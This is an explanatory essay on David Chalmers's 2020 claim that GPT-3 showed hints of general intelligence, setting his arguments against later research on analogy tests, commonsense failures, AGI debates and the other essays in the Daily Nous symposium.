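# David Chalmers on GPT-3 in the 2020 Daily Nous symposium "Philosophers On GPT-3"

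## What Chalmers wrote about GPT-3, and where

On July 30, 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers described GPT-3, a new language model from OpenAI, as "instantly one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced". Chalmers teaches at New York University and is best known for the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processing in a brain comes with any experience. He wrote this in a short essay, "GPT-3 and General Intelligence", one of nine that Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues published as *Philosophers On GPT-3* on Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers. He also wrote that GPT-3 was showing hints of general intelligence, by which he meant ability across many domains.

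### GPT-3

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. Given an opening, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a letter, a story or some computer code. What the model learns in training is stored in its parameters, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts.

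GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design except for one change to how the network relates the words of a text to each other. They trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and the rest from a more selective set of web pages, two collections of books and the English-language Wikipedia. The Common Crawl text was 570 gigabytes after filtering, about fourteen times the 40 gigabytes used for GPT-2. Henry Shevlin, another of the nine essayists, gave the size of GPT-3's training text as 45 terabytes, over a thousand times GPT-2's, but that was the size of the crawl before filtering.

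The novelty lay more in how people could use the model. People had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which changes the model's parameters through further training on that task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead write an instruction or a few worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model is to continue), without changing the parameters. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. They call it "zero-shot" when the prompt contains an instruction but no examples, "one-shot" when it contains one example, and "few-shot" when it contains several, usually 10 to 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once.

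In LAMBADA, one of the tests Brown and colleagues used, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage marks the missing word as the last one, so a language model also gives some probability to longer continuations, which lowers its accuracy. Fill-in-the-blank examples at the top of the prompt show the format, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several. With a single example it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needs more than one to identify the pattern. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and found that the benefit from examples often grew with size. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training, and their term covers both.

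Amanda Askell, who also wrote for the symposium, compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam and doing somewhat worse on the others as a result. She compared in-context learning to walking into a series of exams and doing fairly well on them after looking at the instructions and some sample questions.

### The summer of 2020

Few people could try GPT-3 for themselves. On June 11, OpenAI (2020) announced an online interface to its models, in a private beta for which users had to request access. Its programme for academics began with "a very limited number of researchers" and drew tens of thousands of applicants. Synced (2020) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the field, had asked for access repeatedly and was still waiting in early August. Most readers therefore knew GPT-3 only from samples that others had posted, and people tend to post the good ones.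 Shevlin warned of this and added that anyone who used the model would soon run into glaring mistakes. Chalmers did have access, and in the comments under the essays he answered a reader with text he had got from GPT-3 after two or three attempts.

Reactions to GPT-3 ranged from awe to irritation. An MIT Technology Review headline expressed both: *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The article quoted a San Francisco developer who said using the model felt "like seeing the future", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." Academic philosophers were mostly not part of this discussion, and the editor of Daily Nous later recalled that most of the site's readers had not heard of GPT-3 at the time.

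### The symposium

"Philosophers On" is a Daily Nous series of group posts on current topics. Annette Zimmermann, a political philosopher then at the University of York and Harvard, guest-edited the GPT-3 post and arranged its nine essays in three groups.

| Group | Contributor and post in 2020 | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and Intelligence | David Chalmers, New York University | "GPT-3 and General Intelligence" |
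| | Amanda Askell, OpenAI | "GPT-3: Towards Renaissance Models" |
| | Carlos Montemayor, San Francisco State University | "Language and Intelligence" |
| Power, Justice, Language | Annette Zimmermann, University of York and Harvard | "If You Can Do Things with Words, You Can Do Things with Algorithms" |
| | Justin Khoo, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | "What Bots Can Teach Us about Free Speech" |
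| | Regina Rini, York University | "The Digital Zeitgeist Ponders Our Obsolescence" |
| Creativity, Humanity, Understanding | C. Thi Nguyen, University of Utah | "Who Trains the Machine Artist?" |
| | Henry Shevlin, University of Cambridge | "A Digital Remix of Humanity" |
| | Shannon Vallor, University of Edinburgh | "GPT-3 and the Missing Labor of Understanding" |

In her introduction, Zimmermann asks readers to take the essays as "brief thoughts" to prompt discussion, not as worked-out position papers, and she thanks the contributors for writing "on very short notice". Chalmers's piece is under a thousand words long, with no experiment of his own and very few references, so it would be a mistake to judge it by the standards of a journal article.

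Askell, a research scientist at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and was the only contributor employed by the company that made the model. She is still less enthusiastic about it than Chalmers. She calls GPT-3 "far from human level" on most tasks and presents it as an experiment in scaling up the methods of the previous few years.

### The sentence in its paragraph

Chalmers begins by saying that GPT-3 "contains no major new technology". He describes it as GPT-2 made about a hundred times larger, and GPT-2 as an enlargement of earlier models. This agrees with OpenAI's paper. However, he says GPT-3 has 98 layers (the successive stages of processing in the network), while Brown and colleagues list 96, a difference that does not affect his argument.

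Chalmers opens the next paragraph with "Nevertheless", and the famous sentence follows, so he is calling GPT-3 important despite its lack of technical novelty. He wrote "instantly" when OpenAI's paper was two months old and the first outside users had had the model for a matter of weeks, before GPT-3 had much of a record to judge.

Chalmers finds GPT-3's generality more remarkable than its fluent writing. The model was trained only to predict text, yet it showed some skill at many unrelated tasks. He did find it "disconcerting" to see GPT-3 produce a plausible interview with him. He also thinks it is closer than any earlier system to passing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it from a human, though he adds that "closer" does not mean "close". But he regards these abilities as a more polished version of what GPT-2 could already do.

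Chalmers also considers later models. "The point is not so much GPT-3 but where it is going", he writes, and he asks what to expect of GPT-4 and beyond if the step from GPT-2 had brought this much. His opening concession supports this extrapolation, although he does not explain why. The gain came from size and data, and OpenAI could increase both, whereas a gain that came from a new invention might have had to wait for another invention to be repeated. Two models are little evidence of a trend, but Brown and colleagues tested eight model sizes, which gave the extrapolation somewhat more support than Chalmers mentions.

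Chalmers also uses the word "mindless", which appears in the MIT Technology Review headline, but for nearly the opposite purpose. The magazine's article called GPT-3 mindless to deny that its output showed "genuine smarts". Chalmers applies the word to the training, which he describes as mere analysis of the statistics of language, and he is fascinated that such a process might still lead to general intelligence.

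### Intelligence, consciousness, understanding and agency

In the second half of the essay, Chalmers turns to philosophy. He mentions some ethical questions (bias, lost jobs, deception, and the risk of building something more powerful) but sets them aside. He then asks whether GPT-3 is intelligent, conscious, an agent, or capable of understanding, and warns that none of these questions has an easy answer.

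Chalmers is most willing to credit GPT-3 with intelligence, though only "at least a weak form", and only if intelligence is measured by behaviour. He says he is open to the idea that it is conscious, but doesn't claim that it is. He calls understanding "the big question" and leaves it unanswered, because GPT-3 does much that would require understanding in a person but never connects its words to perception or action. He suspects that philosophers will have to break the concept of understanding into parts and rebuild it to deal with such models.

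Chalmers writes that GPT-3 "does not look much like an agent", since it seems to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He suggests that it may instead be a chameleon "that can take the shape of many different agents", or an engine that drives many agents from inside. If it is an engine, he says, perhaps we should assess the systems built around it for consciousness and aims, rather than GPT-3 itself.

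Askell describes the behaviour behind the chameleon image. GPT-3 continues as the character introduced at the start of the prompt, praising science as Sarah, who likes it, and criticizing it as Bob, who thinks it is nonsense. She explains that the model has absorbed patterns from the many different people who wrote its training text, so it has no steady identity or set of beliefs from one prompt to the next.

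In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers recalls the chameleon remark and develops it into an objection: many hold that consciousness requires some unity, and these models lack it. He considers this perhaps the deepest obstacle to consciousness in language models, but he expects it to be temporary. People with dissociative identity disorder are highly disunified and still conscious, he argues, and developers could train a model to simulate one particular individual. He has kept the engine picture longer. In the abstract of a later lecture, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that users converse with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. A quasi-agent is much closer to an agent than anything he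 granted GPT-3 in 2020, but he still distinguishes it from the model.

Zimmermann summarised the symposium in *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog. She quoted Chalmers on the chameleon and on understanding, but not his sentence about GPT-3's importance.

### His hedges

Chalmers qualifies his claims throughout the essay. He writes that GPT-3 shows "hints" and "glimmers" of general intelligence, that its work is "full of glitches and mistakes", and that it plays chess and Go, "albeit not especially well". He places the summer of 2020 at a "peak of inflated expectations" and predicts a "trough of disillusionment" to follow. Both phrases come from the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe how enthusiasm for new technologies rises, collapses and partly recovers. He is sure that language models face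 limits in principle, for instance with perception and action, but thinks engineers may be able to get around them by coupling the models to other mechanisms.

Chalmers was also cautious about human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought it was "probably decades away", but that the timelines were shortening.

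## Hints of general intelligence: the argument and the evidence

Chalmers bases his case for seeing general intelligence in GPT-3 on the range of things it could do and the kind of training that produced those abilities. He discusses these two reasons together in a few paragraphs, but they rest on different premises, and different evidence bears on each.

### The argument from range

Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

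1. Earlier AI systems did well only in specialised domains, such as game-playing.
2. GPT-3 has some ability in many domains, and it picks up new tasks from a few examples although nobody programmed it for them.
3. General intelligence is ability across many domains.
4. So GPT-3 shows at least hints of general intelligence.

Chalmers supports step 2 with a short list of things GPT-3 can do: play chess and Go, write computer programs from informal instructions, and design machine learning models. He singles out the programming as significant but doesn't say why. His reason is presumably that a system that writes programs can take on any task a program can do.

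Under step 3, a system needs a wide range of abilities but no particular level of skill. GPT-3's chess therefore counts in its favour even though it plays poorly. A dedicated chess program would beat it easily but could do nothing else. How a system gets its results is also irrelevant to step 3, and most later critics attack the argument on this point.

The doubtful part of step 2 is the claim that GPT-3 picks up tasks "on the fly", since its training data may have included similar tasks. OpenAI's researchers left that question open. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, investigated it by looking inside three small open models given the task of completing patterns of three arbitrary words, such as ones in which the third word repeats the first. Google's Gemma 2-2B completed that pattern correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten.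 Wessel then recorded the activity of a few attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text, while the model read ten examples. Copying that activity into a run with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%.

So Gemma already had the mechanism for following the rule before it was given any examples, and the examples mainly strengthened the signal. If GPT-3 worked the same way, "learn" was too strong a word for what it did with a prompt. The argument from range still holds, because a system that acquired many abilities in training and can use them when prompted still has many abilities. But those abilities would come from the training rather than the prompt, and training is the subject of Chalmers's other argument.

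### The argument from prediction

1. GPT-3's training is mindless, since it only analyses the statistics of language.
2. Predicting text really well takes some of the capacities that make up general intelligence.
3. GPT-3 predicts text well enough to have developed "glimmers" of those capacities.
4. So mindless training can produce them.
5. GPT-3 gained a great deal over GPT-2 from size and data, so larger models may gain more.

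The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Chalmers asserts in half a sentence. Arithmetic shows what he may have had in mind. To continue "347 + 289 =" correctly, a model must either have memorized the sum or compute it, and the web does not contain a full list of three-digit sums to memorize. In OpenAI's own tests, which Blunt cites in *Imitating Imitation*, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, yet only 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems appeared with their answers anywhere in its training text. A model with 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's size, got only around 10% of three-digit problems right, so the skill emerged with scale, as step 5 would predict.

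GPT-3's accuracy also fell quickly as the numbers got longer, to about 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit ones. A child who has learned to carry can keep doing it with longer numbers, so what GPT-3 had learned was narrower than addition. Still, it had learned more than a set of memorized sums, and "glimmers" seems a fair word for what it showed.

How capable a model can become from text alone is a separate question, which researchers were still debating years later. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts two of them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model", including people's hopes and motivations. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had written with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence". Chalmers's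 step 2, that good prediction needs *some* general capacities, is weaker than Sutskever's claim. LeCun and Browning could accept it and still deny that more text would supply the rest.

### Copycat and the letter strings

Chalmers works through only one example, letter-string analogies, which comes from his time as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory. Hofstadter had introduced these puzzles in the early 1980s. In a typical one, abc changes to abd, and the task is to say what iijjkk changes to.

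Changing abc to abd moves the last letter one place along the alphabet. Doing exactly that to iijjkk gives iijjkl, but most people answer iijjll because they see three pairs and treat kk as the counterpart of c. The solver has to notice the pairs unprompted and then loosen the rule from "last letter" to "last group". Hofstadter's group thought that analogies in general involve this kind of adjustment, which is why they treated such small puzzles as a test of intelligence.

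Melanie Mitchell, a fellow student of Chalmers, spent years writing Copycat, a program meant to solve the puzzles in a way that could plausibly model human thought. Its preferred answers largely matched those of the people she surveyed, although it could solve far fewer kinds of puzzle than they could. Chalmers reports that Mitchell had since tried GPT-3 on the same puzzles and that it did "a reasonable job", giving iijjll, for example. He ranks it below Copycat, but emphasizes that Mitchell built Copycat for analogies, while GPT-3 had no fine-tuning for them.

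The tests Mitchell had made public by then were informal. She described them on August 5, 2020, six days after the symposium, in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* GPT-3 did "abysmally" at first. People on Twitter then told her to put spaces between the letters, because of how GPT-3 divides up its input, and it began to give right answers. She posted them with the joke "Copycat is toast". To her surprise, several prominent users took this as proof of human-like cognition, and she replied that such "scattershot tests" did not justify such conclusions. Her article does not mention Chalmers, whose claim was milder than those she objected to, but her warning applies to any argument that relies on the early posts.

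Mitchell then tested GPT-3 more carefully, giving it each prompt five times because its answers vary. The results below cover plain alphabetical strings and strings with repeated letters.

| Puzzle | Solved examples in the prompt | Answer people prefer | Correct trials out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three letters | 1 | ijl | 5 |
| Six letters | 2 | rstuvx | 0 |
| Seven letters | 3 | efghijl | 5 |
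| Three pairs | 0 | iijjll | 0 |
| Three pairs | 1 | mmnnpp | 5 |
| Four pairs | 1 | qqrrssuu | 2 |
| Five pairs | 2 | eeffgghhjj | 1 |
| Three groups of four | 3 | rrrrssssuuuu | 0 |

Chalmers quotes the puzzle with three pairs and no solved example. GPT-3 never answered it with a string of letters, and once replied "It's a trick question." Given one solved example, GPT-3 was right every time on a puzzle of the same form, but with one more pair it was right two times out of five.

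GPT-3's failures did not match human ideas of which puzzles are hard. It never found the pattern in puzzles that depend on group length, where groups of one, two and three letters should become groups of one, two and four, though people often miss that pattern too. Yet it was right on all five trials with s-st-stu, where the last group has to grow to stuv, and on four out of five with a longer string of the same kind.

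Mitchell called GPT-3's performance mixed and was surprised that it did reasonably well on some of the problems. Her main complaint was that people make analogies without first studying solved examples, so a system that needs them has missed the purpose of the problems. She also suspected, but had not tested, that GPT-3 might be copying the pattern of the earlier answers and ignoring the "if abc changes to abd" part of the question. She concluded that it was not doing "anything like human analogy-making", and that robust performance would probably need something quite different from a statistical language model.

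Chalmers's "reasonable job" is about right for the easier puzzles if the prompt contains an example. The tests give less support to the word "general", since having four pairs instead of three would make little difference to a solver who understood the idea of moving the last group along.

### Shuffled alphabets

Two years later, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave new letter-string puzzles to 57 undergraduates and to text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3. The model was given no solved examples, and its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the students. Both did worse as the two strings became less alike, and they tended to fail on the same types of puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version further with human feedback, so it is not the model that Chalmers wrote about, but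 Webb and colleagues found that earlier versions also did well in some settings.

Critics suspected that GPT-3's success depended largely on the familiar order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the letters in a random order, printed the new alphabet in the prompt and made some of the steps two letters long. The same version of GPT-3 then scored below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle. Its performance held up on the other two, which only required deleting a repeated letter or sorting the given letters, so it never had to find the next letter in the new order.

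Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the fullest comparison. They tested 263 people and three models on puzzles in which they had moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, where the two strings differ only in their letters, people averaged 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%, including puzzles with the ordinary alphabet. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger. Everyone did badly on harder puzzles. When the solver had to stretch the rule in two ways at once, people got 31.7% right and GPT-4 21.9%.

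In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Webb, Holyoak and Lu offered another explanation in reply to Hodel and West and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position in a list, and that language models are notoriously bad at counting. They therefore let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up the letters' positions, and did about as well as the people in the study. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

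This is a good reason not to read the low scores as simply a failure of analogy, but the experiment changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length first, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could mostly name the next letter in a made-up alphabet. The models were also brittle on a test that involves no alphabet, filling in the missing entry in a grid of digits. When the gap was somewhere other than the usual bottom-right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, although it could correctly identify where the gap was. People's accuracy did not fall.

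Newer work has looked for the cause inside the models. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) examined two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The models represented "antonym" in much the same way across languages, with only modest differences between question formats, but they had no such stable representation of "next" or "previous". Their representation of "next" depended partly on familiar lists such as the alphabet and the days of the week, which would explain why models do worse with a reordered alphabet. But Wessel found that the smaller Llama 3.1 model represents a rule about repeated words almost independently of the words themselves, so it seems to have abstracted one kind of rule and not another. All of these are open models much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the findings explain the old scores better than they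 predict new ones.

### Critics in 2020

Letter strings test one narrow skill. In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 on everyday situations in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They wrote openings of short stories for GPT-3 to continue, and a colleague ran them because OpenAI had refused the pair access. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half and remove the top. It did better with someone who stirs hot coffee with a pen, which starts to melt.

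Of 157 results, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly call these numbers "essentially meaningless", because they had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 handled well. The individual failures still matter, though they do little to weaken the argument from range, since Chalmers expected glitches and claimed only hints of general intelligence. They are a bigger problem for the argument from prediction. GPT-3 wrote fluent, plausible-sounding prose about juice and doorways but got the facts about them wrong, so a model could evidently become very good at predicting text before it had much grasp of everyday physics.

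The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-author Massimo Chiriatti wrote that seeing the beginnings of general AI in GPT-3 was "merely uninformed science fiction", and supported this with three tests. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 but answered 50000 to x + 40000 = 100000. When they asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it produced a rambling dialogue between a man and a boy. When they asked for its view of black people, it wrote an interview with a man who held racist opinions.

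Blunt's reply, *Imitating Imitation*, criticizes all three prompts. The equation used numbers of a size that OpenAI had already reported as a weakness, rather than the three-digit arithmetic at which GPT-3 did unexpectedly well. The other two prompts ended with a stray closing quotation mark, which suggests that a character in a story has just finished speaking. GPT-3 is built to continue text, and both times it continued the story. Floridi and Chiriatti also did not report their number of attempts or their settings. Blunt agrees with them that GPT-3 would fail the Turing test and that models of its kind can produce racist text. But three prompts, two of them badly formed, are far too little evidence that Chalmers's kind of reading was science fiction.

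### The forecasts in late 2026

Chalmers has been proved right about where GPT-3 was leading. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, up from a best score of about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025. AI has also settled open problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

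This supports Chalmers's extrapolation better than it supports his "mindless path". According to The Yale Review, developers now train their models well beyond predicting text, on human feedback and on reasoning through hard problems. Text prediction proved to be an excellent foundation, but the record of these later systems cannot show that it would have been enough by itself.

Chalmers suggested addressing the limits on perception and action by coupling the models to other mechanisms. GPT-4 did this on a small scale when it used code to find its place in a shuffled alphabet. In a larger test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Language models can therefore act through a body,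 at least in simulation, though even the best one often failed.

Chalmers's most specific forecast was that human-level AGI was "probably decades away". Less than six years later, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that it had arrived (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and sort the evidence into three levels. Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises these as ordinary conversation and literacy, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models had reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

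Philosophers objected at once in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet the commentary dismisses the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system that can't do so falls short of the definition. Tim Maudlin criticised the reliance on behaviour. A large enough table of ready-made replies could produce all the right outputs without any intelligence, so how a system arrives at its answers matters. That objection would also count against the argument from range, though less against Chalmers, who had limited his verdict to behaviour.

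In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues have weakened the definition of AGI. They argue that the term used to mean flexible, reliable competence in new situations, which success on benchmarks does not establish. They also play down AI's mathematical proofs as fast recombination of known techniques on sometimes obscure problems. The Unique Games proof has since made that argument outdated, but their point about reliability does not depend on it.

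*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a smaller complaint, that the *Nature* commentary uses "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably. Chalmers had distinguished them more clearly, finding hints of general intelligence in GPT-3 while estimating that human-level AGI was decades away. That estimate was much too cautious by the standard of Chen and colleagues, but by the standard of Marcus and his co-authors, AGI has not arrived and "decades" may still be right.

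## Understanding, speech, justice and art: the other eight essays

Even if a system met any of these definitions of AGI, it might not understand its own words. Chalmers left this question open for GPT-3, which had no perception or action to connect its words to. He asked whether it could learn what happiness and anger are from statistical connections alone. Shannon Vallor and Carlos Montemayor both denied that GPT-3 understood, but their reasons had little to do with its lack of perception or action.

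### Words without senses

Chalmers raised the worry that language models do not understand, because genuine understanding requires senses and they have none. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had published a related argument in 2020, and a reader recommended their paper in the comments under the essays by Zimmermann and colleagues.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the text of an address he gave in January 2023, rejects the second premise. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never sensed anything. It might be an AI that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, so he takes it to be possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. One theory that would rule it out is that every concept consists partly of sensory experience.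 He finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and his argument needs only one kind of thought that doesn't require the senses.

He then imagines giving the pure thinker language. It could come to think about Barack Obama by reading sentences about him, much as people do who know him only from newspapers. The name reached those sentences through a chain of speakers that began with Obama, and Chalmers thinks this chain is enough to connect the thought to the world. The word "red" is harder, because a reader with no colour vision could use it knowledgeably and still grasp it only in part. By the same reasoning, a system that had never felt anger would presumably have only a partial grasp of "anger".

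Some of Chalmers's evidence comes from experiments. Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues found that a model trained on text about colours arranges them internally in nearly the same way as a model that also processes images. The text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did about as well on standardized tests as the version that also took images. Neither result shows that the models understand anything, and Chalmers says explicitly that he has rebutted one argument against understanding but hasn't argued for it. His rebuttal also infers that something is possible because it is conceivable, and many philosophers distrust that inference.

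### Understanding as labour

Vallor's essay places the fault elsewhere. In steps, her argument is:

1. Intelligence requires understanding.
2. Understanding is a labour that people sustain together over a lifetime, so no single piece of behaviour can amount to it, however clever.
3. GPT-3 has no history. It produces every text afresh, "untethered to its previous efforts".
4. So GPT-3 does not understand and is not intelligent, and the same will be true of its next, more powerful version.

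Vallor describes this labour as the daily work of building and repairing the connections that tie people to each other and to the things, times and places of a shared world. Her main example is an essay on whether AI can be conscious, which the philosopher Raphaël Millière had prompted GPT-3 to write. The essay switched sides every few sentences. Vallor saw no sign in GPT-3's output of an attempt to work out a position that would hold up when other people questioned it.

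Vallor expanded the essay in February 2021 as *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, which compares each of GPT-3's tasks to reaching the flanks of Everest by catapult. She also changed the first premise without drawing attention to it. Understanding had been a basic component of "intelligence" in the 2020 essay, and she now called it a basic component of "human intelligence". She dropped the prediction about the next version of GPT-3 from that passage and wrote that she expected "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence". The 2021 position is easier to defend, because the success of later models in mathematics and programming does not count against it. But it also leaves less disagreement with Chalmers, who had credited GPT-3 only with a weak, behavioural form of intelligence.

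The third premise was nearly right about GPT-3. The model took in its own earlier words while continuing a text, but nothing carried over to the next text. Many current systems do keep information between runs. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that are inactive most of the time. A scheduled task or other event starts the agent, which does its work, saves information about what happened for the next run, and becomes inactive again. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) deals with agents for tasks that take days or weeks. In August, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent sets itself follow-up tasks across sessions. These systems are still the exception, since developers usually build and test agents for one episode at a time, according to the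 survey *Always-On Agents* (2026).

So the third premise is false of some systems built on language models. It is closer to true of the model itself, which knows about earlier runs only through stored notes. Whether those notes count as the system's own history depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Chalmers has a reason to count them, because in 1998 he and Andy Clark argued that tools outside the head can be part of a person's mind.

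Vallor could reply that keeping records is a small part of the labour she describes, which includes repair. The evidence favours her on this point. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. Having a history lowered the agents' scores. An agent with no memory scored 0.31, while one that only added to its notes scored 0.21, as did one that replaced old entries with the newest.

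Engineers may fix that defect, however, and Vallor thinks the obstacle is more fundamental. She would have to rely on the second premise, and in particular on the claim that understanding is social. The survey's examples include a customer-support agent that carries one case across many sessions and several human operators. That agent doesn't start afresh each time, so if it isn't taking part in a shared project, there must be some other reason.

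### Joint attention and the inside of the model

Montemayor, too, thinks GPT-3 lacks something social. In Montemayor's account, creatures communicate to satisfy the needs that come with living in an environment. Among people, this depends on joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. A parent and child looking at a dog together can settle what "dog" means without a definition. Montemayor thinks animal communication rests on similar capacities for attention, which also support trust, and that GPT-3 was far from having them.

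In *Language and Intelligence* (2021), a journal article that develops his symposium essay of the same title, Montemayor argues that members of a linguistic community never merely respond to each other by recognising patterns. They also establish common ground, or what each can take for granted in the conversation, which they can do only together. A system without communicative intentions may pass for intelligent and still produce unreliable exchanges, which worried him because OpenAI was about to sell access to GPT-3 widely. He does not rule out intelligent machines, and in the symposium he asks why a machine that answers questions accurately, and not by luck, should be considered no more intelligent than a toaster. He also suspects that people find GPT-3 uncomfortable partly because their own online conversations have lost the attention and trust he describes.

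In a long comment under the essays, a reader objected that several of them made GPT-3 sound like a triumph of brute force. The reader was almost certainly Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies neural networks, since the comment cites a 2018 paper by Buckner as the reader's own. Buckner accepted that GPT-3 is trained to predict the next word, but noted that before each prediction the network builds dozens of internal representations of every word in the text, covering its grammar, meaning and relations to words that may be paragraphs away. A mechanism called "attention" then gives more weight to the words that matter most for the prediction.

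Buckner illustrated this with an imagined exchange. A user tells GPT-3 that Bob has died, and that the two of them talked every day and used to play Frisbee in the park. GPT-3 replies that Bob was a great man, and the user answers that Bob was a dog. Buckner expected the correction to make GPT-3 give less weight to the talking and more to the Frisbee, so that everything it wrote afterwards would suit a dog. People redirect each other's attention in much the same way. Buckner had access only to GPT-2 and asked someone with access to GPT-3 to try the exchange.

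Nobody yet knew how to interpret these representations, as was also conceded in the comment. Researchers have since made some progress by changing a model's internal activity and observing how its output changes. Wessel used this method in the experiment where copied activity made Gemma follow a pattern without examples. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, examine what researchers can learn from such interventions about how models represent things. Grzankowski argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that philosophers should judge models by this sort of evidence, and he criticizes engineers at Microsoft for trying to assess a GPT model's intelligence from its outputs.

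Buckner was right that "just statistics" is a poor description of what happens inside these models. This is a stronger objection to Vallor's remark that nothing "under GPT-3's hood" could do the work of understanding than it is to Montemayor's position. In the Frisbee example, one party redirects the other, but GPT-3 need not be aware that it and the user have the same dog in mind. Buckner claimed only a family resemblance between the two kinds of attention. He also proposed remedies for what the essayists found missing, such as connecting GPT-3 to visual networks and giving it a separate memory for important events in its past conversations. The stored records of always-on agents are a simple version of such a memory.

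### Roish, and signs of sentience

Amanda Askell thought it hard to say whether GPT-3 understood language without a definition of understanding precise enough to tell a model that has it from one that lacks it. Askell asked whether a model must be able to refer to the world to understand, and whether it needs data other than text to do so. Chalmers's later argument about Obama is an answer to both questions: reference may be necessary, but text can supply it.

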